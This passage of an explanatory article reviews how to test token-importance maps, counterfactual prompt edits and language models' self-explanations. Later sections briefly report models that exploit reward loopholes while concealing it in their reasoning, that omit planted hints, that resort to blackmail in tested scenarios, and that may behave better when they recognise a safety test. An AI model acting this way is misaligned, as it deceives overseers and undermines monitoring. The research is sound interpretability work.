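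Basu and Chakraborty build the random comparison into the test itself. ICE keeps the top 20% of tokens, deletes or replaces the rest, and measures how much of the original prediction survives:

retention = (s_kept − s_empty) / (s_full − s_empty)

Here s is the model's score for its original answer, and s_empty is its score when the prompt contains the instruction but no text. Subtracting s_empty corrects for any bias the model has towards one label before it sees the text. ICE then repeats the calculation with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of those selections that the map beats, so 50% means the map is no better than chance.

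In the ICE paper's example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. Retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. If this beats 46 of the 50 random selections, the win rate is 92%. That is still weak evidence for a single text, because ICE's formula gives a p-value of (1 + 4) / 51, or about 0.10. The findings are therefore based on averages over hundreds of inputs.

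Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, for a total of 56 combinations. With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of them, and 14 of those used gradients. A few were close enough to 50% that they may not differ from chance, but others were clearly worse. For example, on some film reviews, the gradient map highlighted "a" but not the adjectives, and did worse than every random selection.

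They also tried filling the gaps with random tokens from other texts, after removing words that give away a label. For Llama-3.2-3B on sentence pairs, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other, attention won 86.4% of comparisons when tokens were deleted and 42.6% when they were replaced. On long film reviews, attention's win rate for the same model rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the sentence pairs, it was about 77% in both tests.

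Replacement isn't clearly the better test. Basu and Chakraborty describe it as closer to normal text, but in their example it produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which is ungrammatical. Agreement between the two tests is more informative than either result alone, because they damage the text in different ways. Blank tokens were the worst choice, cutting attention's win rate from 60% to 13% with GPT-2 on short reviews.

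Rewording the instruction can matter as much as the choice of replacement. With GPT-2 on the sentence pairs, gradient scores had a win rate of 14.7% under one prompt and 68.6% under another. A method's result under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to its result under another.

The random comparison also shows why high comprehensiveness can mean little. Basu and Chakraborty removed whole steps from written reasoning in 120 tests and applied two separate pass criteria, a comprehensiveness above 0.5 and a win rate above 55%. The criteria disagreed in 53 tests, and in 49 of those only comprehensiveness gave a pass. On one set of questions, Llama-70B had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of 19%, because removing almost any step would have changed the answer.

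Maps that look right to people did no better. On the sentence pairs, Basu and Chakraborty compared each map's win rate with its overlap with words that people had marked as important. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for all three models and both kinds of scores. This comparison used only one dataset, and with roughly 400 inputs per model, it could reliably detect only correlations of 0.14 or more, so a weak link may exist. But *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* had already warned that matching people's choices may not bring high sufficiency or comprehensiveness, so human agreement is a poor substitute for a removal test.

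### Tests with a known answer

Removal tests have no correct map to compare with, but researchers can create one by planting the reason for an output. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) does this with partly synthetic data. Suppose we add a made-up word to many film reviews, label them all "negative", and train a classifier on them. If the classifier then labels glowing reviews "negative" whenever they contain the word, we know it relies on that word, which a good map should rank first. In tests of this kind on four popular methods, some configurations that earlier work had dismissed found the shortcuts better than those it had recommended.

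The planted word is easy to find because it works alone and always points to the same label. A method that finds it may still fail when a label depends on two words together. The test also requires training a model, so it evaluates a scoring method in general, not its scores for a particular output.

Another test is to randomize a trained model's weights and check whether the scores change. Adebayo and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) with saliency maps, which show the score for each part of the input. They randomized the weights all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer. If the scores are gradients, they should change. For example, the gradient of f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give new scores. If a map looks the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it can't be explaining what the network learned. In a second test,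 they trained a network on shuffled labels and checked whether its maps differed from those of a network trained on the real labels.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two methods for images, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the network's weights. Both methods alter the gradients as they pass back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested methods that do not alter the gradients and found that all of them responded to random weights.

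*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened this verdict by showing that the result depends on the images. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. Its maps may have barely changed in the original test because there was only one object to highlight. Passing is also weak evidence that a method's scores are right, because a method that computed meaningless scores from the weights would pass too.

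### A password in a long prompt

Known-answer tests can also work with an ordinary language model, without any training. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid one sentence in a long, unrelated text, saying that the password to "the zone of Hagazin" is "Yin". They ended the prompt with a question about the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they computed scores for the answer and measured the hit ratio, which is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the secret sentence and the question. The rest of the prompt was designed to be irrelevant to the answer.

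The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, averaged over different positions of the secret. I added the last two columns, calculated from the hit ratios and the roughly 72 relevant tokens in each prompt. They show how many times higher the average relevant token scored than the average irrelevant one.

| Scores | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Relevant vs irrelevant, 1,000 | Relevant vs irrelevant, 10,000 |
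|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient saliency | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Input times gradient | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO | **45.3%** | **15.4%** | **10.7** | **25.2** |

TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values, TDD follows shifts in the predicted tokens, AtMan reduces the attention to each token, and AT2 learns how much weight to give each attention head. At 10,000 tokens, these four and the two gradient methods put over 94% of their scores on irrelevant text. An AT2 map of a 1,000-token prompt gave a lot of weight to punctuation and common words.

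Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the methods collapse in long prompts, but the last two columns suggest a milder reading. A hit ratio falls as the irrelevant text grows, even if a method separates relevant from irrelevant tokens equally well, because the tiny scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens add up. By the ratio of averages, every method did better at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000. However, a few irrelevant tokens could still have the highest scores despite these averages, and a user who adds up scores by passage could still be badly misled.

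Another of their experiments supports the milder reading. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and checked whether Qwen3-14B still answered correctly. With AT2's scores, accuracy was 82.1% after deleting a tenth of the tokens and 81.2% after deleting half. It fell to 56.0% after deleting nine tenths, while the baseline that scores all tokens the same fell to 3.6%. The scores were evidently good enough to identify text the model didn't need.

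ABO, or attention bias optimization, is their proposed fix. It adds an adjustable number α_i to the attention that every head in every layer pays to token i, then searches for the values that minimise

−log p(answer) + λ Σ_i σ(α_i)

The first term rewards numbers that make the answer more likely. In the second term, σ maps each α_i to a value between 0 and 1, so the sum penalises extra attention to many tokens at once. The final α_i are the scores.

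ABO roughly doubled or tripled the best rival's hit ratio in most tests, but at 10,000 tokens about 85% of its total score still went to irrelevant text. When nine tenths of the tokens were deleted from the question-answering prompts, ABO's scores preserved 65.1% accuracy, compared with 56.0% for AT2's. ABO needs a separate search for each explanation, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results vary between runs. They call the scores causal by construction, but the search finds tokens that would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more, which may not be the tokens that produced the answer in the original run. Looking up a password is also an unusually simple test, since a summary or a chain of reasoning has no equally obvious set of relevant tokens.

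### When two methods disagree

Two maps of the same output often differ. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) shows maps of a single tweet that partly contradict one another. A simple measure of disagreement is the overlap between the top words. If the top two words are "boring" and "dull" in one map of the film review and "boring" and "photography" in another, the overlap is one out of two. A rank correlation compares the whole maps, but it can be low just because the methods order the unimportant words differently.

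Evaluations haven't identified a single best method. LIME did best in DeYoung and colleagues' removal tests. Atanasova and colleagues used a wider set of criteria and found that gradient-based methods did best overall across three tasks and three types of network. One of their criteria was whether two copies of a network, trained from different random starting points, received similar importance scores for a text when their internal activity on it was similar.

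Two maps can disagree without either being wrong, as when leave-one-out and Shapley values differ on "dull" and "boring", or when the maps have different targets. If the maps share the same target and input units, a useful test is to delete the words they disagree on and rerun the model. If deleting "photography" changes nothing, either alone or together with "boring", the second map has probably scored it too high. Averaging the maps would hide the conflict and could give "photography" a fairly high score.

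### Checks for a single map

For an output that matters, a user can do most of the useful testing in about 100 runs of the model:

1. Delete the top-scoring units, singly and together, and record the fall in the target.
2. Delete 50 random selections of the same size and count how many cause a smaller fall. In a short text, try every selection. The film review has 36 pairs of words, so "dull" and "boring" have only 35 rivals.
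3. Repeat both steps with replacement text. If the map beats the random selections in only one version, treat the result as unsettled.
4. Plant a sentence with an invented fact in a document of similar length, ask about it and see where it ranks. Move the sentence around, because a method may favour the start or end of a prompt.
5. Compute a second map with a different kind of method, and test the words on which the two disagree.

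The randomly selected units should resemble the top-scoring ones in features such as length. If the five top-scoring sentences are long and the five random ones are short, the random ones will usually matter less, and the map will outperform the random selection because of length alone. Users should also choose the number of units before looking at the results, since trying many cut-offs and reporting the best one makes almost any map look good. The test with random weights is worth running once for an unfamiliar scoring method but need not be repeated for each output.

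## What token scores cannot show, and what editing the prompt can

Removal tests check what happens when a word is deleted, so token scores can pass every one of them and still mislead a user who wants to know what would happen if "boring" became "slow", or if the praise in a review were stronger. For a family of scoring methods that includes integrated gradients and Shapley values, the scores alone provably cannot settle such questions in general.

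### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Consider two very simple models with a single numerical input t:

f(t) = t

g(t) = 3t − 2t²

The functions f and g both output 0 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1. With a baseline of 0, the output changes by 1 in both cases, so any method whose scores add up to that change must give t, the only input, a score of 1. But at t = 1, f is rising with slope 1, while g has passed its peak (at t = 0.75) and is falling with slope −1. Increasing t to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.88. A user who takes the positive score to mean that increasing t increases the output is therefore right about f but wrong about g.

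A score of zero can mislead in the same way. The function h(t) = 0.5 + |t − 0.5| is identical to f from t = 0.5 upwards, so it responds just as strongly to small changes around t = 1. But its score is 0, because it outputs 1 at both t = 0 and t = 1.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that this happens far beyond such toy functions. Its theorem covers every scoring method that is complete and linear. Here φ_j is the score of input j, F is the model's output, and the baseline can be one input or a collection of inputs.

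- **Complete** has the same meaning as for integrated gradients, except that the baseline output can be an average: Σ_j φ_j = F(x) − E[F(X)], where X is a random input from the baseline.
- **Linear** means that when the model is a sum of separate functions, F(x) = Σ_j F_j(x_j), each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Now suppose that a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours near the actual input, such as "the output rises with x_j" and "the output falls with x_j". The user looks at the scores and applies some rule, which may involve chance. Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly recognises the first behaviour, in the worst case over all models that have it. Sensitivity is the same probability for the second behaviour. The theorem states that

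specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No rule based on the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. The functions f and g both have a score of 1, so a rule must answer "rises" with the same probability, q, for each. It is then right about f with probability q and about g with probability 1 − q, which add up to 1. Guessing achieves the same total, whether by flipping a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or by always answering "rises" (1 + 0).

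The general proof shows how to construct such pairs. For a model that is a sum of separate functions, completeness and linearity imply that the score of x_j is F_j(x_j) minus the average of F_j over the baseline. We can therefore choose any behaviour close to x_j, extend the function beyond that neighbourhood with straight lines, and adjust their slopes until the baseline average gives the score we want.

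### What the theorem leaves untouched

The construction requires an input that can vary continuously, a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood, and a type of model flexible enough to represent the constructed functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last requirement, but linear models do not, and most scoring methods describe them correctly.

Text meets these conditions only partly. Integrated gradients works on embeddings, which vary continuously, but a small change to an embedding rarely produces another word. Shapley values for text usually treat each word as either present or absent, so there are no nearby values to test. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. The underlying problem certainly applies to text, since two models can respond identically to every deletion from a review and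 still differ when "slow" replaces "boring".

The theorem doesn't cover some questions. Complete scores do give the total effect of moving the whole input to the baseline. Leave-one-out, which isn't complete, directly measures the effect of deleting one word. The plain gradient, which isn't complete either, distinguishes f from g, with values of 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change, but "small enough" may be much smaller than any change the user cares about.

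The theorem also describes the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on real models. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five with tables and three with images. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the scores showed which direction raised the output, and whether the input mattered more than most others. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The experiments show that the problem occurs in ordinary trained networks, but not how common it is in chatbots, because none of the networks was a language model.

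Later theory suggests that the problem isn't limited to complete methods. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove that, for sufficiently complex functions, a gradient doesn't rule out any pattern of predictions that the model's output hadn't already ruled out. This is because the function can bend just beyond the point where the gradient is measured. Gradients become informative if the user also knows that the slope can't change quickly. The proofs are for tabular data, and the paper leaves text for later work.

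### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to define the question precisely and then run the model on many changed inputs. Suppose we want to know whether increasing an input by up to δ ever changes the output by ε or more, and that the output can't change faster than L per unit of input. We try n random values in that range and look for any change. The method never raises a false alarm, and its probability of finding a real effect is

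1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a probability of 92%. But if ten inputs can change at once, reaching a probability above 90% takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

Random changes don't work for a prompt of several hundred words, because nearly every combination of replacements is nonsense. A practical alternative is to form a hypothesis about what caused the output, edit the prompt to test it, and see whether the model's output changes. The edited prompt is called a counterfactual prompt.

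Chatbots usually sample their words at random, so one run of each version of the prompt is not enough. If a model makes an error in half its responses, a single correct answer after an edit is little evidence that the edit helped. With 30 responses to each prompt and error rates near 50%, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 25 percentage points between two identical prompts. With 10 responses to each, the gap can exceed 40 points. When the output being explained is a single token, users of an open-weight model can avoid this noise by reading the token's probability directly.

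Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the whole procedure in a pipeline called CHIVE, short for "Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits". It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The software runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes/no question for recognising the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
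3. **Investigate.** An AI agent proposes causes and tests them with 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the software collects 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the fixed question for each one.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues keep only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

An investigation of this kind costs about $1.90 in Claude model fees: $0.96 for the investigation itself, $0.75 for verification and $0.20 for screening. Running the model under study costs extra. A shorter version, with fewer edits and 10 responses per prompt, costs about $0.90.

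The result includes a written explanation and a list of edits with their measured effects. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects as fact, because the agent may have misread its experiments or overlooked another cause.

### A coding error that depended on two names

In one investigation, a user wanted a 50-line animation script explained. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so the results of randomNum(10, 2) run from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

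The agent then tried other names:

| Parameter names | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| max, min (original) | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

The pattern suggests that Gemma relied on what the names implied instead of on the arithmetic. "Upper" and "lower" also imply the limits of a range, and they caused more errors than any other replacement. The surrounding code wasn't responsible, since the error rate was 93% when the agent gave Gemma the function alone. Adding a comment that explained what the two parameters did lowered the rate only to 73%.

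The agent's interpretation of another edit is less convincing. It suspected that Gemma was keeping quiet about a bug to seem helpful, so it asked Gemma explicitly to look for bugs. The error rate fell by 44 percentage points, to 43%, but the agent recorded the hypothesis as refuted because many errors remained. Such a large fall shows that the wording of the request also mattered, though it may not show that Gemma was holding back.

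### What one number per token leaves out

A token map would also have missed that, in the randomNum results, "max" and "min" have most of their effect together, like "paint" and "dry" in the earlier review. With the error rate as the target, leave-one-out gives them scores of 70 and 80 percentage points, although replacing both names lowers the rate by only about 83. Their Shapley values, about 37 and 47, don't show that either name alone causes few errors. These scores are approximate because the replacement names differed slightly between the edits. A method would have to score pairs of words as well as single words to show the interaction, and a prompt of 500 words has 124,750 pairs.

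A score also doesn't show how the model interpreted a word. Gemma was asked for a short script introduction for the tabloid headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and wrote about the actor's secret donations, scholarships and a camp for disabled children. When "Fans" replaced "Crew", the charity story disappeared. A token map might well have highlighted "Crew", but that would not have shown that Gemma took "gave" to mean giving money to particular people. The edit doesn't prove this either, since "crew" and "fans" differ in other ways. But if this interpretation is right, naming other recipients should change the story in predictable ways, which further edits could test.

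Madsen and colleagues deal with interpretation by building it into the model. Steerling-8B splits the logit of each output token into contributions from named concepts, plus a remainder that no concept explains:

ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

A contribution from a concept like "charity" would show directly how the model had read the headline. However, a concept's name may be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Ordinary open-weight models have no layer of named concepts.

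An output can depend on features of the prompt other than its words, such as the order of a list. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. In its chain of thought, it gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Token scores for the original prompt could be high for the show's name, but they would not separate the effect of the name from the effect of its position.

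Other causes lie mostly in the model's training. Gemma wrongly explained the expression "*&a5" in some decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisations. It gave the same explanation without the surrounding code, apparently because it had memorised the association. When a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, Qwen3-8B described a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. With a fictional name instead, it described a peace-seeking leader in 3 of 30. A map of token scores could correctly highlight "Wilson", but it wouldn't show what the model had learned about him in training.

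Token scores can still help an investigator choose what to edit. When a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared only once in the prompt, as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. Nobody computed a token map for this prompt, but a map should easily show when the model copies a rare word from one place. In a long prompt, that could save many guesses.

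### Do tools that read a model's activations help?

Karvonen and colleagues also used the measured edits to evaluate tools that read a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. They tested three kinds:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen token.
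- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of active features, each with a short label.

Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the predictor, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It could use one of the tools up to five times before answering. The test included only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15, so that the correct answers were clear.

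The table shows the results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts, including repeats with two other predictors. Each number is the probability that the predictor gave a higher rating to a randomly chosen edit that worked than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | **0.814** | **0.819** | **0.793** |
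| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, and for Gemma with more tool calls or more tokens per call. This was unexpected, because similar tools had helped investigators find hidden habits that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Such habits tend to leave concepts in the activations that don't belong in the conversation. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, and the predictor needs to know whether that part is connected to the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two for only 3 of 479 edits that worked.

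This experiment did not test token-importance scores. They might do better than the activation tools, because a token score estimates the connection between a piece of the prompt and the output, which the activation tools rarely provided. But many of the edits replaced words instead of deleting them, and a score for a word's presence may be a poor guide to the effect of replacing it. Karvonen and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could run the comparison. They would probably have to leave out removal-based scores, because the rules prohibited tools that alter the prompt, which comes close to running the experiment itself.

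A capable model could predict the effects of edits fairly well just by reading the conversation, so an explanation is useful for predicting those effects only if it adds something a careful reader would miss.

### Edits that change more than one thing

An edit shows the combined effect of everything it changes. If someone rewrites a paragraph to make it more polite and also shortens it, a different output could be due to either change. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model check each edit for this problem, and it flagged about a tenth of them.

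The risk of changing more than intended is greatest when a language model does the rewriting. Reber, Richardson and colleagues studied this in *RATE* (2024) with reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. They asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, but it also tended to correct typos. The difference in reward between the original and the rewrite therefore included the effect of the corrections.

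Their solution is to rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites. Suppose a negative review with typos has a reward of 2. A positive rewrite without typos gets 6, and when GPT-4o turns that version negative again, the result gets 3. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that sentiment is worth 4 points. Both rewrites are free of typos, and comparing them gives a difference of 3, so the other point came from correcting the typos.

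Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect must simply add to the effect of the intended change. The method fails if, for example, GPT-4o makes texts longer when it turns them positive and shorter when it turns them negative. The method is also meant for averages over many texts, so it is less reliable for explaining a single output.

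When some details in a prompt depend on others, we can change one detail alone or also change those that depend on it. Both experiments are valid, but they answer different questions. Suppose we want to know how an applicant's education affects a model's assessment of a CV. If we change only the degree, we measure the model's response to the degree itself, but we may create an unrealistic CV in which someone without a medical degree has worked as a surgeon. If we also change the jobs that depend on the degree, the CV stays realistic, but the result includes the effect of the jobs.

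In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) make this choice explicit by specifying in advance which characteristics influence which others. They generate CVs and other texts from those rules. To edit a text, they change one characteristic, update everything that depends on it, and keep all other details the same, including the writer's persona and the template, so they know exactly what changed and why. Some models, including GPT-4o, barely responded to changes in demographic characteristics such as race, possibly because of training meant to prevent discrimination.

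Editing a model's own reasoning causes a different problem, because the model might never write the inserted sentence on its own. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that such edits had small and unstable effects on decisions. They recommend resampling, which means letting the model continue from the same point many times and choosing the continuations that have the desired property. Comparing the final answers then shows how much that property matters in reasoning the model would actually produce. When they resampled scenarios in which a model resorts to blackmail, they found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision, although a reader could easily take them for the motive.

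### When no clean edit exists

For some behaviours, nobody can find an edit that isolates a cause. The name of a character in a generated story may change from "Sarah" to "Anna" after almost any small change to the prompt, so finding an edit that changes the name doesn't explain much. In CHIVE's results, between a third and two thirds of the proposed edits failed a filter that required a concrete explanation, such as a specific phrase that triggers the behaviour. The randomNum case is therefore clearer than a typical investigation.

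Even a clean edit only shows what the model does with that prompt. Günther and colleagues prove that for complex functions, knowing any finite number of changed inputs that get a different label reveals nothing certain about any other input. Renaming "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" doesn't guarantee that "x" and "y" would work too. The seven pairs of names in the table make it likely because they fit a simple rule, but that rule could fail on the next pair.

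The hardest cases are those where the suspected cause is something the model inferred. Suppose a model behaves unusually well in a safety test, and its developers wonder whether it recognised the test without saying so. They could make the prompt look more like ordinary use, but that would mean changing names, details and perhaps the task itself, any of which could affect the behaviour. They could also ask the model whether it thought it was being tested, but they couldn't check its answer with an edit that changes only whether the prompt looks like a test. Karvonen and colleagues consider cases like this the most important use for tools that read activations, and they regard the tools' failure on easier cases as a bad sign.

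## Asking the model for an explanation

Asking a model why it gave an answer takes only one more prompt. The wording of that prompt determines what kind of claim the model returns, and some kinds are much easier to check than others.

### Six ways to ask

The table shows six requests about the film review that the model labelled "negative". The replies are invented.

| Request | Possible reply | How to check it |
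|---|---|---|
| Key words | dull, boring | Delete the words and run the model again |
| Ranking | 1. boring, 2. dull, 3. plot | Delete the words in that order |
| Numeric ratings | boring 0.9, dull 0.8, lovely −0.4 | Compare with the measured effect of each word |
| Redacted text | A ___ plot and ___ dialogue, but lovely photography | Ask for the label of the redacted text |
| Minimal edit | A clever plot and sharp dialogue, but lovely photography | Ask for the label of the edited text |
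| Free text | The criticism of the plot and dialogue outweighs the praise for the photography | No single test covers it |

The model generates numeric ratings in the same way as any other text, although they look the most precise. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* asked ChatGPT to rate the importance of each word and its own confidence in the label. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) report in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that these numbers were poorly calibrated. A rating of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that deleting the word would lower the probability of the label by 0.8, and it is safer to use only the order of the ratings.

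The request should also define "important". Madsen and colleagues asked for the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment. For the film review, that list has to include "lovely", because if only the criticism were removed, a reader would see the praise and call the review positive. If the request is instead for the words that made the model answer "negative", the list should leave out "lovely".

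It is best to ask the model to name a fixed number of words. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that an explanation that repeats the whole input will always mention the words that mattered, so it passes any test that only looks for omissions. A list of exactly two words can't pass this way, and we can compare it directly with the top two words of a token map. If more than two words mattered, though, the list will leave some out.

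### Before or after the answer

If we ask for the explanation after the answer, the label is already in the text, but if we ask for it first, the model predicts the label from an input that includes the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that asking first may change the decision the explanation was meant to explain. Siegel and colleagues found that models tended to give more extreme label probabilities when they explained first.

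Whether the model writes its explanation before or after its answer also affects which kind of faithfulness the explanation can have. Siegel and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where the text correctly describes what the answer depended on. An explanation written after the answer can't be causally faithful, but it can still be an accurate description.

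It makes sense to ask the model to explain an answer after it has given it, with the answer still in the conversation. If the original prompt has to include the request, running it once without the request shows whether the answer stays the same.

### Why a good explanation may have little to do with the answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that a model's explanation of its own output is an output like any other. Training rewards replies that people find convincing, and people can't see the model's computation, so an accurate explanation and an invented one earn the same reward if they are equally convincing.

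The model may still have access to the relevant information. When the explanation follows in the same conversation, attention lets the model use the vectors it computed while reading the review and predicting the label. Madsen and colleagues add that the same weights produce the answer and the explanation, so the model could in principle simulate its own behaviour. But a model can write a good explanation without using those vectors or simulating itself.

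An explanation can also be right without any such access. A model that labels reviews and explains labels much as people do will usually name the right words. Siegel and colleagues suspect that this accounts for some of the faithfulness they measured. The film review is therefore a weaker test than a case like Qwen3-8B's choice of *Phineas and Ferb*, where the model cited the show's popularity and not its position in the list.

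### Checking a claim in a fresh session

Madsen and colleagues tested key words, redactions and minimal edits with a procedure that needs only text:

1. Ask for the label, and allow "unknown" as an answer.
2. Ask for the explanation, and use it to change the text.
3. Open a new session and ask for the label of the changed text, with the same wording as in step 1.

A minimal edit passes if the model gives the edited review the requested label. Key words and redactions pass if the model can no longer classify the sentiment. A new session is necessary because the old one contains the request, and a model with "edit this review so that it is positive" in its context may answer "positive" for that reason alone.

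The test covered Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023, and the results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. Llama 2 70B's minimal edits were consistently faithful only on film reviews, while the key words it named were faithful only on two other tasks. On film reviews, the much smaller Mistral 7B was far better than the other models at naming key words, and Falcon 40B was best at redaction. Rewording the requests made little difference to Llama 2 70B's results. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the same test works with any current chatbot.

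A failed check is weaker evidence than a passed one, since another wording or another sample might have produced a faithful explanation. But passing isn't enough to make an edit informative, because a model could get the new label by rewriting the whole review. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore also checked whether the edits were as small as possible. The models' edits typically produced the intended label, but the researchers still concluded that such explanations are unreliable.

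### Planted hints

We can rarely test a free-text explanation by deleting a word from the input. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues instead added something to the prompt that could change the model's answer, then checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate the method with a question about 3!, which equals 3 × 2 × 1. The options are (A) 3 and (B) 6, and the model correctly picks B. The tester then adds that the suggested answer is A. If the model switches to A and its chain of thought doesn't mention the suggestion, the explanation is unfaithful.

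Newer models have also failed such tests. *The Explainability Trap* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that when Anthropic gave hints to its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, the model mentioned them in its chain of thought only 25% of the time on average. In another part of that research, models that could earn rewards by exploiting incorrect information did so more than 99% of the time and mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Young (2026) found that reasoning models acknowledge misleading hints less often in their final answers than in their reasoning.

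Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the hint as a hint, and so can't be expected to report it. Even then, the explanation leaves out what changed the answer. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) raise a more serious limitation in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*: a hint test detects only the influences that the tester thought to plant.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) studies concepts already in a question instead of planting new ones. It measures which concepts most affect the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions them. Tests of three models on two sets of questions also revealed patterns in what the explanations left out.

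### Eleven models and a user's suggestion

A hint test that counts only omissions would give a perfect score to a model that credits the hint every time, whether or not it used it. In October 2026, Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested for both omissions and false credit in *Did the Model Use That?* They gave eleven frontier models 1,708 questions, about half trivia and the rest about common misconceptions. Each question appeared once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one, in the form "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They told the models to end with a line naming any supplied information their answer depended on, or "none".

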